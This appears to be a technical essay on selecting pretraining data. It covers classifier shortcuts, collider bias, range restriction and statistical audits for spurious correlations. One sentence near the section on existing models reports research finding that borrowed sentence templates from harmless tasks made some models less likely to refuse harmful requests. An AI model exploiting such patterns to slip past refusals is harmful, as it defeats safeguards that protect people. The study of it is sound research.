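Nait Saada and colleagues argue that classifier-selected text can be better than the good examples themselves, even when good examples are plentiful. They first used an OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20% of the pool, which they treated as a large set of good examples. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and used it to select the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. But the 20% was also filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a strict cutoff with a loose one. It is weak evidence that filtered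 web pages are better than textbooks or other text that people have selected with care.

#### The data-conditioning test

The same paper proposes a test of whether a score measures quality in a broader sense. Suppose one model trains on a clean dataset and another on a dirty one, with the same amount of text. The clean dataset is *better data-conditioned* if

loss of the clean-trained model on dirty text ≤ loss of the dirty-trained model on dirty text

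With perfect training, a model trained on clean text could at best tie with one trained on dirty text at predicting dirty text, because nothing would beat training on the kind of text used in the test. In practice, clean text can be so much easier to learn from that it helps even with predicting dirty text.

Nait Saada and colleagues first tried the test on datasets where they controlled quality by shuffling the tokens of some documents. Models trained on less shuffled data mostly did better on more shuffled data too, as the definition requires. Sorting data by the OpenOrca classifier's scores did not produce this pattern. When they divided the pool into separate score ranges, models trained on some of the middle ranges predicted text in the top 5% better than a model trained on that 5%, perhaps because those ranges were more varied.

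So the classifier's score does not rank web text from clean to dirty the way scrambling does. It is less clear whether this counts against using it, because a selection can do badly here just by leaving out junk, as with the held-out loss in the AutoData tests. The result is better taken as a reason to be careful with the word "quality". Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject, and that the main benefit of filtering is removing bad text, not finding a small set of perfect pages.

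### When filtering becomes too strict

If the score is only partly related to usefulness, raising the cutoff should eventually stop helping. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested this with a fastText classifier that compared ordinary web pages with OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gao built six training sets by discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Every set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text could not explain the differences between the models.

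Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost all tasks, the most heavily filtered set did not give the best model. The best setting varied by task, and some tasks showed no clear trend. The reported error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

Gao attributes the fall in accuracy to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A strict filter may select pages with surface features that the classifier rewards, but this alone need not make the selected text worse. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus an unrelated bonus for style, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Pages that score 2 points above the mean will then average 1 point above the mean in quality. A stricter cutoff therefore still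 raises average quality, but half as fast as it raises the average score. For accuracy to fall, the filter must also be removing something that the model needs.

The likely explanation, based on a second experiment, is that the classifier favoured pages like those in OpenWebText2 and discarded other good text along with the junk. Gao measured how much of each training set looked like books and how much looked like medical abstracts. Both are well edited, so a filter that recognised good writing in general should have increased their shares. But the share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Medical text began to disappear even earlier.

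The best cutoff differs between studies. Li and colleagues got better results with a stricter cutoff, with a CORE score of 41.0 when they kept the top 10%, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for French and Spanish in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. Keeping 15% instead of 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish. The 0.4-point Spanish gain may be noise, because changing only the random sample used to train the classifier moved French accuracy by 0.8 points. For Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked better than repeating the top 10% ten times.

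The compute budget may explain some of the disagreement. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and all of a pool. Keeping 3% worked best for budgets below 10²¹ computing operations, 10% at around 10²², and 30% beyond 10²³. In the fitted formula, the best share is proportional to the fourth root of compute, so it grows about 1.8 times when the budget grows tenfold. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found none distinguishable from noise. They suggest that the earlier result depends on extrapolation.

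Text that a classifier would reject can still be useful to a model with enough training. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within web pages and added those pages to a training set. A model with 330 million parameters eventually predicted clean text better with most of these additions than without them, but small models did worse with the scrambled pages. One reason for the improvement may be that even a scrambled page shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

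### Length and style as shortcuts in the classifier

A quality classifier learns from labelled data, so it can learn shortcuts. For example, Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave higher scores to shorter text. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so shortness predicted the label "good" in the training data, but it does not make a page better. Selecting text with this classifier would therefore partly select by length, even though nobody chose length as a criterion.

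Selecting OpenOrca documents by length did not remove the length bias until Nait Saada and colleagues also selected ordinary web pages of similar length, so that length no longer distinguished the two sets. The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this bias. A team can check for it by comparing document lengths in the two sets before training and plotting score against length afterwards.

#### The Wikipedia-style test

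Style is harder to check because it usually varies together with content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to change one without the other. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. The instructions were to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from NVIDIA:

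| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract puts the FineWeb-Edu figure at about 7%. Either number is large given that the classifier selects only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also used FineWeb-Edu to test 26 subject areas separately, and the rewritten pages scored higher on average in each one. But all three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated systems would be.

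The scores of individual pages could change much more than the average. A customer's cheerful account of a cup of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which would pass FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 because scores are rounded to whole numbers. The rewrite changed the customer to "a user" and added an encyclopedia-style heading, but the page was still about one person's tea. A lesson plan on binary code, which was already well organised, scored 4.17 before the rewrite and 4.15 after it.

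The higher scores could also be partly deserved. FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt gives credit for coherence and clear writing, so a classifier that follows it should score tidier pages higher. A tidied page may also be better training text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Su and colleagues had already used Wikipedia-style rewriting to improve low-quality data. The rewriting model did not always follow its instructions, and in the lesson plan it added a closing recommendation to educators.

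To find out where the high scores came from, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt. The students' grades were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. This suggests that some of the error comes from the large model's grades, which the small classifier is trained to imitate.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz got the 0.77 from documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, sampled evenly across Llama's grades, so it is not an estimate for web pages in general. Most web pages get low grades, so an even sample contains unusually many high ones, and high grades are the most likely to be too high by chance. The students may also have been stricter at every level, which would lower the average without showing any preference for style.

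The results make a style shortcut likely but don't show how large it is. The tea review is the clearest case, because better organisation cannot turn it into school material. The average rise of 0.30 points could reflect Wikipedia style, clarity or both, and the results don't separate them. The researchers didn't train a model on the newly admitted pages, so the pages' effect on performance is unknown. They also didn't test for the opposite error, where a classifier rejects a good explanation because it is written as a chatty forum post.

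A team could separate these effects with a few hundred pages by rewriting each page twice, once as an encyclopedia article and once as a clear, well-organised post in the author's own voice. The classifier and human graders would then score all three versions, without the graders knowing which is which. If both rewrites improve on the original equally, in the classifier's scores and in the human grades, the classifier is rewarding clarity. If the classifier scores only the encyclopedia version higher than the original, but people grade the two rewrites the same, the classifier is using style as a shortcut.

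Such a shortcut can still be useful for selection. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to score French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. Models trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% without filtering. The Nordic classifier was not trained on any labelled French text, so it must have relied on something the languages share. That could be the meaning of the text or the formatting of Wikipedia articles and instruction data, which supplied many of the good examples. Turki and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between the two.

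Their remedy is to use negative examples that are harder to distinguish from the good documents. They replaced the random pages with pages that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which are usually fluent and well formatted but contain little information. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 41.7% with the French classifier, a gain no larger than the variation from resampling. The approach still makes sense, as matching lengths did, because the classifier can't use tidiness to identify the good documents if both sets are equally tidy.

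## How selection creates or hides a correlation that models exploit

A selection rule can create a shortcut for a model trained on the selected text, even if the feature and the right answer were unrelated in the pool. This happens when the rule removes some combinations of feature and answer more often than others.

### Rejecting one combination more often

Suppose 1,000 reviews in a pool mention a film's soundtrack, and 500 of them are positive. Half of the other reviews are positive too, so a mention of the soundtrack doesn't help predict whether a review is positive. A filter then removes half of the negative reviews that mention the soundtrack and keeps all the others. Of the 750 soundtrack reviews that remain, 500 (67%) are positive, compared with 50% of the other reviews, so a mention of the soundtrack is now correlated with a positive review.

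Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, derive the general formula. Let x be the feature, y the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and r the probability of rejecting a text that has the feature and label 0. If the labels were evenly split, then for every text with label 1 that remains, 1 − r texts with label 0 remain, so

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

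The probability is 0.5 with no rejection, 0.67 at r = 0.5, 0.83 at r = 0.8 and 1 at r = 1. Gardner and colleagues reach the same result by a longer route, in which a person draws examples one at a time and replaces each rejected one with a new draw. If a share f of the texts has the feature, then

- p(x and y = 1) = f / (2 − fr)
- p(x) = (2f − fr) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first by the second makes f disappear, so a rare word can become just as misleading as a common one.

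The number of texts doesn't appear in the formula either. With 750 soundtrack reviews, the measured share of positive ones would have a standard error of about 0.017, and with 75,000, about 0.0017. Collecting more data through the same filter therefore gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value, although it makes the correlation easier to detect with a statistical test.

Gardner and colleagues meant the formula as a rough model of human bias, such as when people writing test items rarely think of using "amazing" in a negative review. They don't claim that people literally draw and reject examples, but a filter does reject them, so the formula arguably suits data selection better than its original purpose.

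They also assume that no single word should predict the label at all, and they treat even the link between "amazing" and praise as spurious. A team that only wants to sort ordinary reviews doesn't have to accept this, because that link will still hold when people use the model. If a share p of the texts with the feature had label 1 in the pool, the share after selection is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

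If 80% of the reviews containing "fantastic" are positive and a filter removes half of the negative ones, the positive share rises to 89%. The word is real evidence of a positive review, but a model trained on the filtered reviews learns to give it too much weight.

Most rules based on text features don't use labels, but they can still reject texts by label indirectly. Reviewers who hated a deafening soundtrack might complain in capital letters, and a filter against capitals would remove their reviews. This makes the word "soundtrack" predict a positive label because the filter removes a larger share of the negative reviews that mention the soundtrack than of other negative reviews. If it removed half of each group, the positive share would rise from 50% to 67% with or without a mention of the soundtrack, and the word would still carry no information about the label.

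Researchers have filtered data this way on purpose to study shortcuts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, started with restaurant reviews rated from 0 to 4. They kept reviews that mentioned ambiance only if the rating was 3 or 4, and other reviews only if it was 2 or less. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the reviews they kept and tested it on reviews with the opposite correlation, where it was less accurate than a model trained without the correlation. Each review was tagged with the topics it mentioned, which made the shortcut easier to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to the same collection, with 4,038 reviews for training and 4,279 counterexamples for testing.

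Wichers and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by instructing the model in the training prompts to rate ambiance reviews higher, then omitting that instruction at test time. Vague instructions worked less well than specific ones, and instructions about the wrong topic did much worse. The method therefore depends on knowing which correlation the filter created.

These filters removed every counterexample, but most real filters would leave some. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the correlation in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They then trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on short texts about these people.

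As ρ increased, the models answered fewer questions correctly about people in the training data, even though that data stated the correct facts. They also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the data, although they had been fine-tuned to do so. Larger models did no better. At ρ = 0.9, most methods for detecting false answers worked poorly. Many of them rely on signs of uncertainty, which are missing when a model is confidently wrong. The results show that a correlation can do harm before it is perfect, but because the data were artificial, they don't establish what strength of correlation is safe in web text.

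LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network learns the shortcut first in a more extreme case, where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A hard cutoff can come close to this case, but only sampling counterexamples less often usually won't.

### Selecting on a combined score

A selection rule can also create a correlation by adding up points for separate features. Suppose length and sentiment are independent in a set of 1,000 reviews. The rule gives each review one point for being long and one for being positive, then keeps every review with at least one point.

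| Review | Number in pool | Points | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and positive | 250 | 2 | 250 |
| Long and negative | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Short and positive | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| Short and negative | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the remaining long reviews are positive, as before, but all of the short ones are positive. A model that classifies every long review correctly and labels every short one positive would be right on all 750 selected reviews but on only 75% of the whole pool.

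The rule can create a correlation between length and sentiment without measuring sentiment directly. Suppose a politeness classifier gives the second point to 80% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. The rule then keeps 200 short positive reviews and 75 short negative ones, so 73% of the short reviews it keeps are positive, compared with 50% of the long ones.

Epidemiologists call this *collider bias*. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues illustrate it in *Collider scope* (2017) with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if you hear the bell and see tails on one coin, you know the other landed heads. The bell is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes, and looking only at cases where it rang makes those causes correlated. In the review example, being kept is the collider, and length and sentiment are its causes.

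Selecting on two features doesn't always link them. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, note that two independent causes stay unrelated if their effects on selection multiply exactly. For text, this means that

chance of keeping a text = a(first feature) × b(second feature)

Two separate cutoffs fit this form, because a text has to pass both. If the features were independent in the pool, they are still independent among the selected texts. A cutoff on a weighted sum doesn't fit, because a high score on one feature can offset a low score on the other, which creates an artificial negative correlation between them.

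The correlation can be large. If two independent features follow bell curves and texts are ranked by their sum, keeping the top half lowers the correlation between the features from 0 to −0.47, and keeping the top 5% lowers it to −0.76. If a team ranked its billion pages by the sum of clarity and educational value and kept the top 5%, the less clear pages it kept would tend to be the more educational ones. A model might then associate unclear prose with reliable content, though this is a guess.

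Weaker selection has much smaller effects. Munafò and colleagues simulated a health study that recruited about 500,000 of 9 million people, close to the team's 5%. A trait and a health outcome each changed the odds of taking part by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 per standard deviation. They then looked for a link between the outcome and a genetic score for the trait, where none existed in the full population. With the strongest settings, a false link appeared in all 100 simulations, but the average coefficient was only −0.008, partly because the genetic score correlated with the trait at just 0.3. The result still supports sampling texts with a probability that rises gently with the score, since a hard cutoff on the total links the features much more strongly at the same keep rate.

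### Hiding a correlation that the model already uses

Removing texts can also make a real correlation look weak or absent. The best-known form is *range restriction*, a problem in research on entrance exams. If a university admits only applicants with high exam scores, the admitted students have similar scores, so the scores seem to predict little about their later grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people admitted.

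*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct from indirect range restriction. Restriction is direct when the selection uses the variable under study, and indirect when it uses another variable that is usually correlated with it. A team that selects pages by length restricts length directly, but may also restrict parse depth indirectly, without measuring it.

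For direct restriction, if two variables have a straight-line relationship with an even scatter, the correlation c in the pool becomes

c′ = cu / √(1 − c² + c²u²)

where u is the feature's standard deviation after selection divided by its standard deviation before. Keeping the top 5% of a bell curve gives u = 0.37, which reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.21. A team that looks for shortcuts only in the selected data might dismiss the feature as harmless. But a model that had already learned the link from other text could go on using it.

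*A ‘compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* points out that a correlation can vanish even if every value of the feature is still present. Suppose a pool has 500 long reviews, 75% of them positive, and 500 short ones, 25% of them positive. If a rule discards eight out of nine short negative reviews, 75% of the remaining short reviews are positive too. Length now seems to have nothing to do with sentiment, because the rule has created a false correlation that exactly cancels the real one.

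#### A test set that flatters the shortcut

The same thing can happen when a team selects its test questions. Imagine a model that judges reviews by keywords such as "fantastic" and "awful". It is right on 95% of short reviews, which usually express one opinion, and on 55% of long ones, which mix praise with complaints. If s is the share of short reviews in the test set, its score is

95% × s + 55% × (1 − s)

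The model scores 95% on a test set of short reviews and 75% on an even mix of short and long ones. If the team had filtered out long reviews to save annotators' time, it would report 95% for a model that does little better than guessing on long reviews.

Selecting the test set by the same rule as the training set seems fair, but it hides the shortcuts that the rule created. If the rule keeps a share k of the pool, then

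accuracy on the pool = k × accuracy on kept texts + (1 − k) × accuracy on dropped texts

A selected test set measures accuracy only on the kind of text that selection keeps. If selection keeps k = 5% of the pool and a model scores 95% on the test, its accuracy on the whole pool could be anywhere from 4.75% to 99.75%. The extremes are unlikely, but the test can't rule them out.

A larger test set wouldn't help, because the selection rule removes every short negative review. One model might classify every review correctly, while another labels every short review positive and classifies the rest correctly. Their outputs differ only on short negative reviews, so they match on every test item the rule could select.

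If a filter removes only some counterexamples, the remaining ones can still reveal the shortcut. With r = 0.5, a model that always answers "positive" when a review mentions the soundtrack scores 67% on those reviews, instead of the 50% it would score without the filter. The overall score is inflated, but a separate score for negative soundtrack reviews would be 0%.

Griffith and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Suppose doctors in London and north-east England choose whom to test for COVID-19 in the same way. A model trained on London's test results would then also do well on the north-east's, partly because of correlations that the choice of patients created. It would do worse on the general population, most of whom had not been tested. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi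 on how widespread such failures can be. In her team's work, the model with the best average score could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data from a new setting.

The simplest protection is to set aside a random sample of the pool before applying any selection rule, and to label the sample even if much of its text looks poor.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In these examples the label was a sentiment, but the same thing can happen with a text's topic. Shaib and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to depend on a link between topic and sentence structure. They took facts derived from Wikipedia, each connecting two names or terms, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, such as country, occupation or genre. They gave each relation its own part-of-speech template. In the template for countries, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental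 association with" the second. They kept the wording vague so that no individual word would reveal the topic.

The training set had 21,606 of these sentences. Shaib and colleagues used it to fine-tune OLMo-2, a family of open models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then asked the models to complete facts in five kinds of wording:

- the exact words used in training
- synonyms in the same pattern
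- antonyms in the same pattern
- random words in the same pattern, such as "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"
- a paraphrase with a different pattern

They tested each fact with its own relation's template, then with the template of a relation from another subject area. The table gives both accuracies for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2.

| Wording | 1B, own → other | 7B, own → other | 13B, own → other |
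|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The versions without instruction training had similar results. Across all six models, accuracy with the exact wording fell by an average of 51 percentage points when the template came from elsewhere. The largest models lost slightly more than the smallest.

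Shaib and colleagues argue that structure can override meaning, since the models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms. But at least one of the antonym prompts isn't a clear opposite. It describes the first item as perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" with the second, which is unclear, but if anything it means that the two are attached. The random words better show how well a model can do from structure alone. Accuracy there was 28% at most across all six models, with either template, so it was not typical for a model to answer "France" to a nonsense question about Paris.

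The vague wording also inflates the drop in accuracy. Because every template means roughly "is associated with", the sentence pattern is the only clue to which fact the researchers want. For example, the prompt "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" used a template that the model had learned for saying what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but a person couldn't have known that either. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to read a subject from a sentence pattern, but much weaker evidence that they would fail half the time on a normal question, such as one that contains the word "country".

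In real text, a subject also never has just one sentence pattern. Shaib and colleagues' design corresponds to r = 1 in the rejection formula, and they did not test weaker links between subject and pattern.

#### Tests on existing models

The paper goes on to test models that other developers had trained, using tasks from FlanV2. This is a collection in which each task has its own fixed set of question templates. Shaib and colleagues replaced words in the templates with synonyms and compared "in-domain" with "cross-domain" accuracy:

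| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look because the paper forms the two groups by selecting on the outcome. For each item, a template counted as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A template that leads to a wrong answer for any reason therefore ends up in the cross-domain group, and it will probably lead to a wrong answer again when a few words are replaced with synonyms. A model that was only sensitive to phrasing would show a gap even if it hadn't linked any pattern to any subject. Dividing the templates by how often they occur with each task in the training data would avoid this problem.

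The samples may also have been very small, since Llama's four in-domain scores on the tweets, across all the kinds of rewording, are multiples of one-sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one-ninth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, so their explanation of the GPT-4o and Llama results is speculative. They did not test reasoning models. They found that borrowing a pattern from harmless training tasks could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the effect may matter for safety as well as accuracy.

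#### Keeping patterns varied within each subject

Shaib and colleagues recommend keeping sentence structure diverse within each subject, which is stricter than requiring diversity across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset covers two subjects and uses two sentence patterns equally often. A diversity score for the whole dataset would be the same whether each subject uses both patterns equally or each has its own pattern. In the first case the pattern gives no information about the subject, but in the second it identifies the subject every time.

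A rule based on syntactic complexity can push a dataset from the first situation towards the second. In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of science and music pages, 20% of each contain a certain pattern. The rule keeps half of the science pages, whether or not they contain the pattern. It also keeps half of the music pages without the pattern but only a tenth of those with it, perhaps because lyrics with the pattern often lack punctuation, which causes parsing errors. Music pages with the pattern are a fifth as likely to remain as science pages with it, so r = 0.8. Among the pages kept, a page with the pattern is about science with a probability of 1/(2 − 0.8), or 83%, up from 50% before selection.

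A team can check for this by counting the most common part-of-speech templates in each subject before and after selection. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive when it is much more frequent within a subject than in the dataset overall. To judge a selection rule, it is more useful to measure how much the filter increased that ratio. Recipes are full of commands and legal contracts are full of conditions, including the ones people will give to the model. Forcing every subject to use the same patterns would discard normal writing. It is more sensible to avoid strengthening the natural links, either by loosening the complexity cutoff for a subject whose patterns have narrowed or by ranking its pages only against each other.

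Nobody has yet shown that this reduces a model's dependence on sentence patterns. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the team didn't study remedies but named training on a wider variety of templates as possible future work.

### Planted correlations and real filters

The experiments with restaurant reviews, surnames and sentence templates all used deliberately planted correlations. They show that models exploit such correlations once they exist. There is less evidence, most of it indirect, about how often ordinary filters create correlations strong enough to matter.

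Real selection changes correlations in other kinds of data. Munafò and colleagues compared a British study of families with a smaller group within it, chosen because their DNA samples were complete. Mothers who smoked were less likely to be in the smaller group, and mothers with a degree were more likely. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a degree, with an odds ratio of 1.01. In the smaller group, the ratio was 1.20. Nobody planted this link, but with 791 people and a p-value of 0.03, it could be chance.

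*BenchScope* (2026) reports that across 4,576 language models, all 15 pairs of benchmarks it compared were positively correlated, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. In a curated subset of 188 models, some of these pairs were negatively correlated. Someone who saw only the subset might conclude that certain abilities trade off against each other.

*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) describes the closest case for text. A random person born in 1801 is about as likely to be a woman as one born in 2001, but among people with Wikipedia pages, the one born in 1801 is less likely to be a woman, because women used to have less access to the kinds of life that made people famous. Being in Wikipedia is therefore a collider, with gender and date as two of its causes. McMilin gave BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words,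 sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". The pronouns the models preferred varied with the year and, in similar sentences, with the country. Larger versions of the models showed no clear improvement.

This correlation came from real text, and the models learned it. But the selection came from history and Wikipedia's editors, not from a program that scores pages. McMilin also inferred the cause from a diagram of how the data arose, without training a model on unselected text for comparison. Old books and newspapers may mention men more often regardless of who has a Wikipedia page.

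Most studies of actual web filters haven't tested whether a model trained on the filtered text learns a new shortcut. Lucy and colleagues, for example, measured which websites the Gopher rules remove but didn't train a model. A direct test would choose one feature and one label, and measure the correlation between them in the pool before and after applying a standard filter. It would then train one model on the filtered text and another on a random sample with the same mix of subjects, and compare the two on the texts that the filter removed.

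## Testing a selected dataset for shortcuts

An audit for shortcuts starts with counting features and ends with experiments on a trained model. Counting can cover thousands of features in minutes, but the experiments take more work, so a team should save them for the features that stand out in the counts.

### Comparing labels before and after selection

First, the team measures how strongly each feature is associated with the label, in a labelled random sample of the pool and again in the selected data. The *odds ratio* is a convenient measure. The odds of a positive label are the number of positive texts divided by the number of negative ones. The odds ratio is the odds among texts with the feature divided by the odds among texts without it. A ratio of 1 means the feature gives no information about the label.

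In another version of the soundtrack filter example, the pool contains 1,200 soundtrack reviews. Half of them are positive, as are half of the other reviews, so the odds ratio is 1. The filter then removes 300 of the 600 negative soundtrack reviews. The odds that a soundtrack review is positive are now 600/300, and the odds ratio is 2.

The change depends only on the filter's keep rates. Let a and b be the keep rates for positive and negative texts with the feature, and c and d the keep rates for positive and negative texts without it. Then

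odds ratio after = odds ratio before × (a × d) / (b × c)

In the example, the factor is (1 × 1) / (0.5 × 1) = 2. If the filter had removed half of all negative reviews, the factor would be (1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 1) = 1. The formula also works when the feature already predicted the label in the pool, because it separates the filter's effect from the existing link.

A numerical feature such as length needs a cutoff, which should be the same before and after selection. For unlabelled pretraining text, a page's subject can serve as the label.

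### The z-test

A feature that occurs in only a few texts can look predictive by chance. Gardner and colleagues propose a simple test for this. If n texts have the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the feature and label are unrelated, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The z-score is the number of standard errors between the observed share, p̂, and the expected share, p₀. The filter left 900 soundtrack reviews, 600 of them positive, so p̂ = 0.667, p₀ = 0.5 and n = 900. The standard error is √(0.25/900) = 0.0167, and z = 0.167/0.0167 = 10, a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

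The value of p₀ should usually be the label's overall share after selection. If the filter had removed half of all negative reviews, 66.7% of the soundtrack reviews would be positive, the same share as in the rest of the data. The test would then raise a false alarm with p₀ = 0.5, but would give z = 0 with p₀ = 0.667.

The cutoff for z depends on how many features the team tests. At a 1% significance level, a single test flags a feature when z is above 2.33. With 61 independent features, as many as the Text Characterization Toolkit measures, that cutoff would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the cutoff to about 3.6 for 61 tests and about 5 for 28,000.

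A strict cutoff makes real biases harder to find in small datasets. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) applied the test to about 5,000 commonsense statements, half of which they had selected because a model was confident they were plausible. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and they concluded that the dataset had relatively few artifacts. But annotators had judged about 78% of the statements implausible. Because that label was so common and the cutoff was corrected for 3,852 words, a word found only in implausible statements would have to occur at least 75 times or so before the test could link it to the label.

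The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, for example to 5%, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It is probably the better choice for a first screening, because a false alarm only requires a further check, while a missed shortcut can spoil the dataset.

The test also assumes that the n observations are independent. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, including repeats within one example. If every soundtrack review used the word three times, this would triple n and raise z by a factor of 1.7 without adding any evidence. Counting each text once avoids the problem.

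#### Frequent words with a slight bias

Gardner and colleagues used the test on SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Its pairs have three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so p₀ was 1/3. They tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary with the Bonferroni correction. The share of one label that a word needs in order to be flagged falls quickly as the word becomes more common:

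| Occurrences of the word | Share of one label needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

Earlier studies had ranked words by how far the share of their examples with a given label was from a third. That ranking favours rare words with an extreme bias, such as "nobody", which occurs almost only in contradictions. The z-test flagged many more words, including very common ones. "For" and "to" had the highest z-values for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

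A slight bias in a common word can help a model more than a complete bias in a rare one. Suppose one word occurs 20 times, always in contradictions, and another occurs 60,000 times, with 36% of its uses in contradictions. Guessing "contradiction" whenever the first word appears would give about 13 more right answers than chance, while doing the same with the second would give 1,600 more. A model can also combine weak clues. If ten independent words each multiply the odds of a label by 1.2, together they multiply them by 6.2, raising an even chance to 86%.

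To test whether models pick up these biases, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-values and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the words with high z-values, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. In a similar test of RoBERTa on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points.

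Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. The groups also mix common, slightly biased words with rarer, strongly biased ones, so the averages don't show how much the slight biases contribute.

The number of flagged words depends on the size of the dataset. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI, it flagged far fewer words. A team comparing its selected data with the pool should therefore use samples of the same size. Otherwise, the selected data may appear to have fewer shortcuts only because there is less of it.

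### Training a model on the features alone

A z-test tests one feature at a time and can miss features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose the reviews left after selection are positive when they are long or contain an exclamation mark, but not both, and all four combinations of these features are equally common. Half of the long reviews are positive, and so are half of the reviews with exclamation marks, so both features have z = 0 even though together they determine the label.

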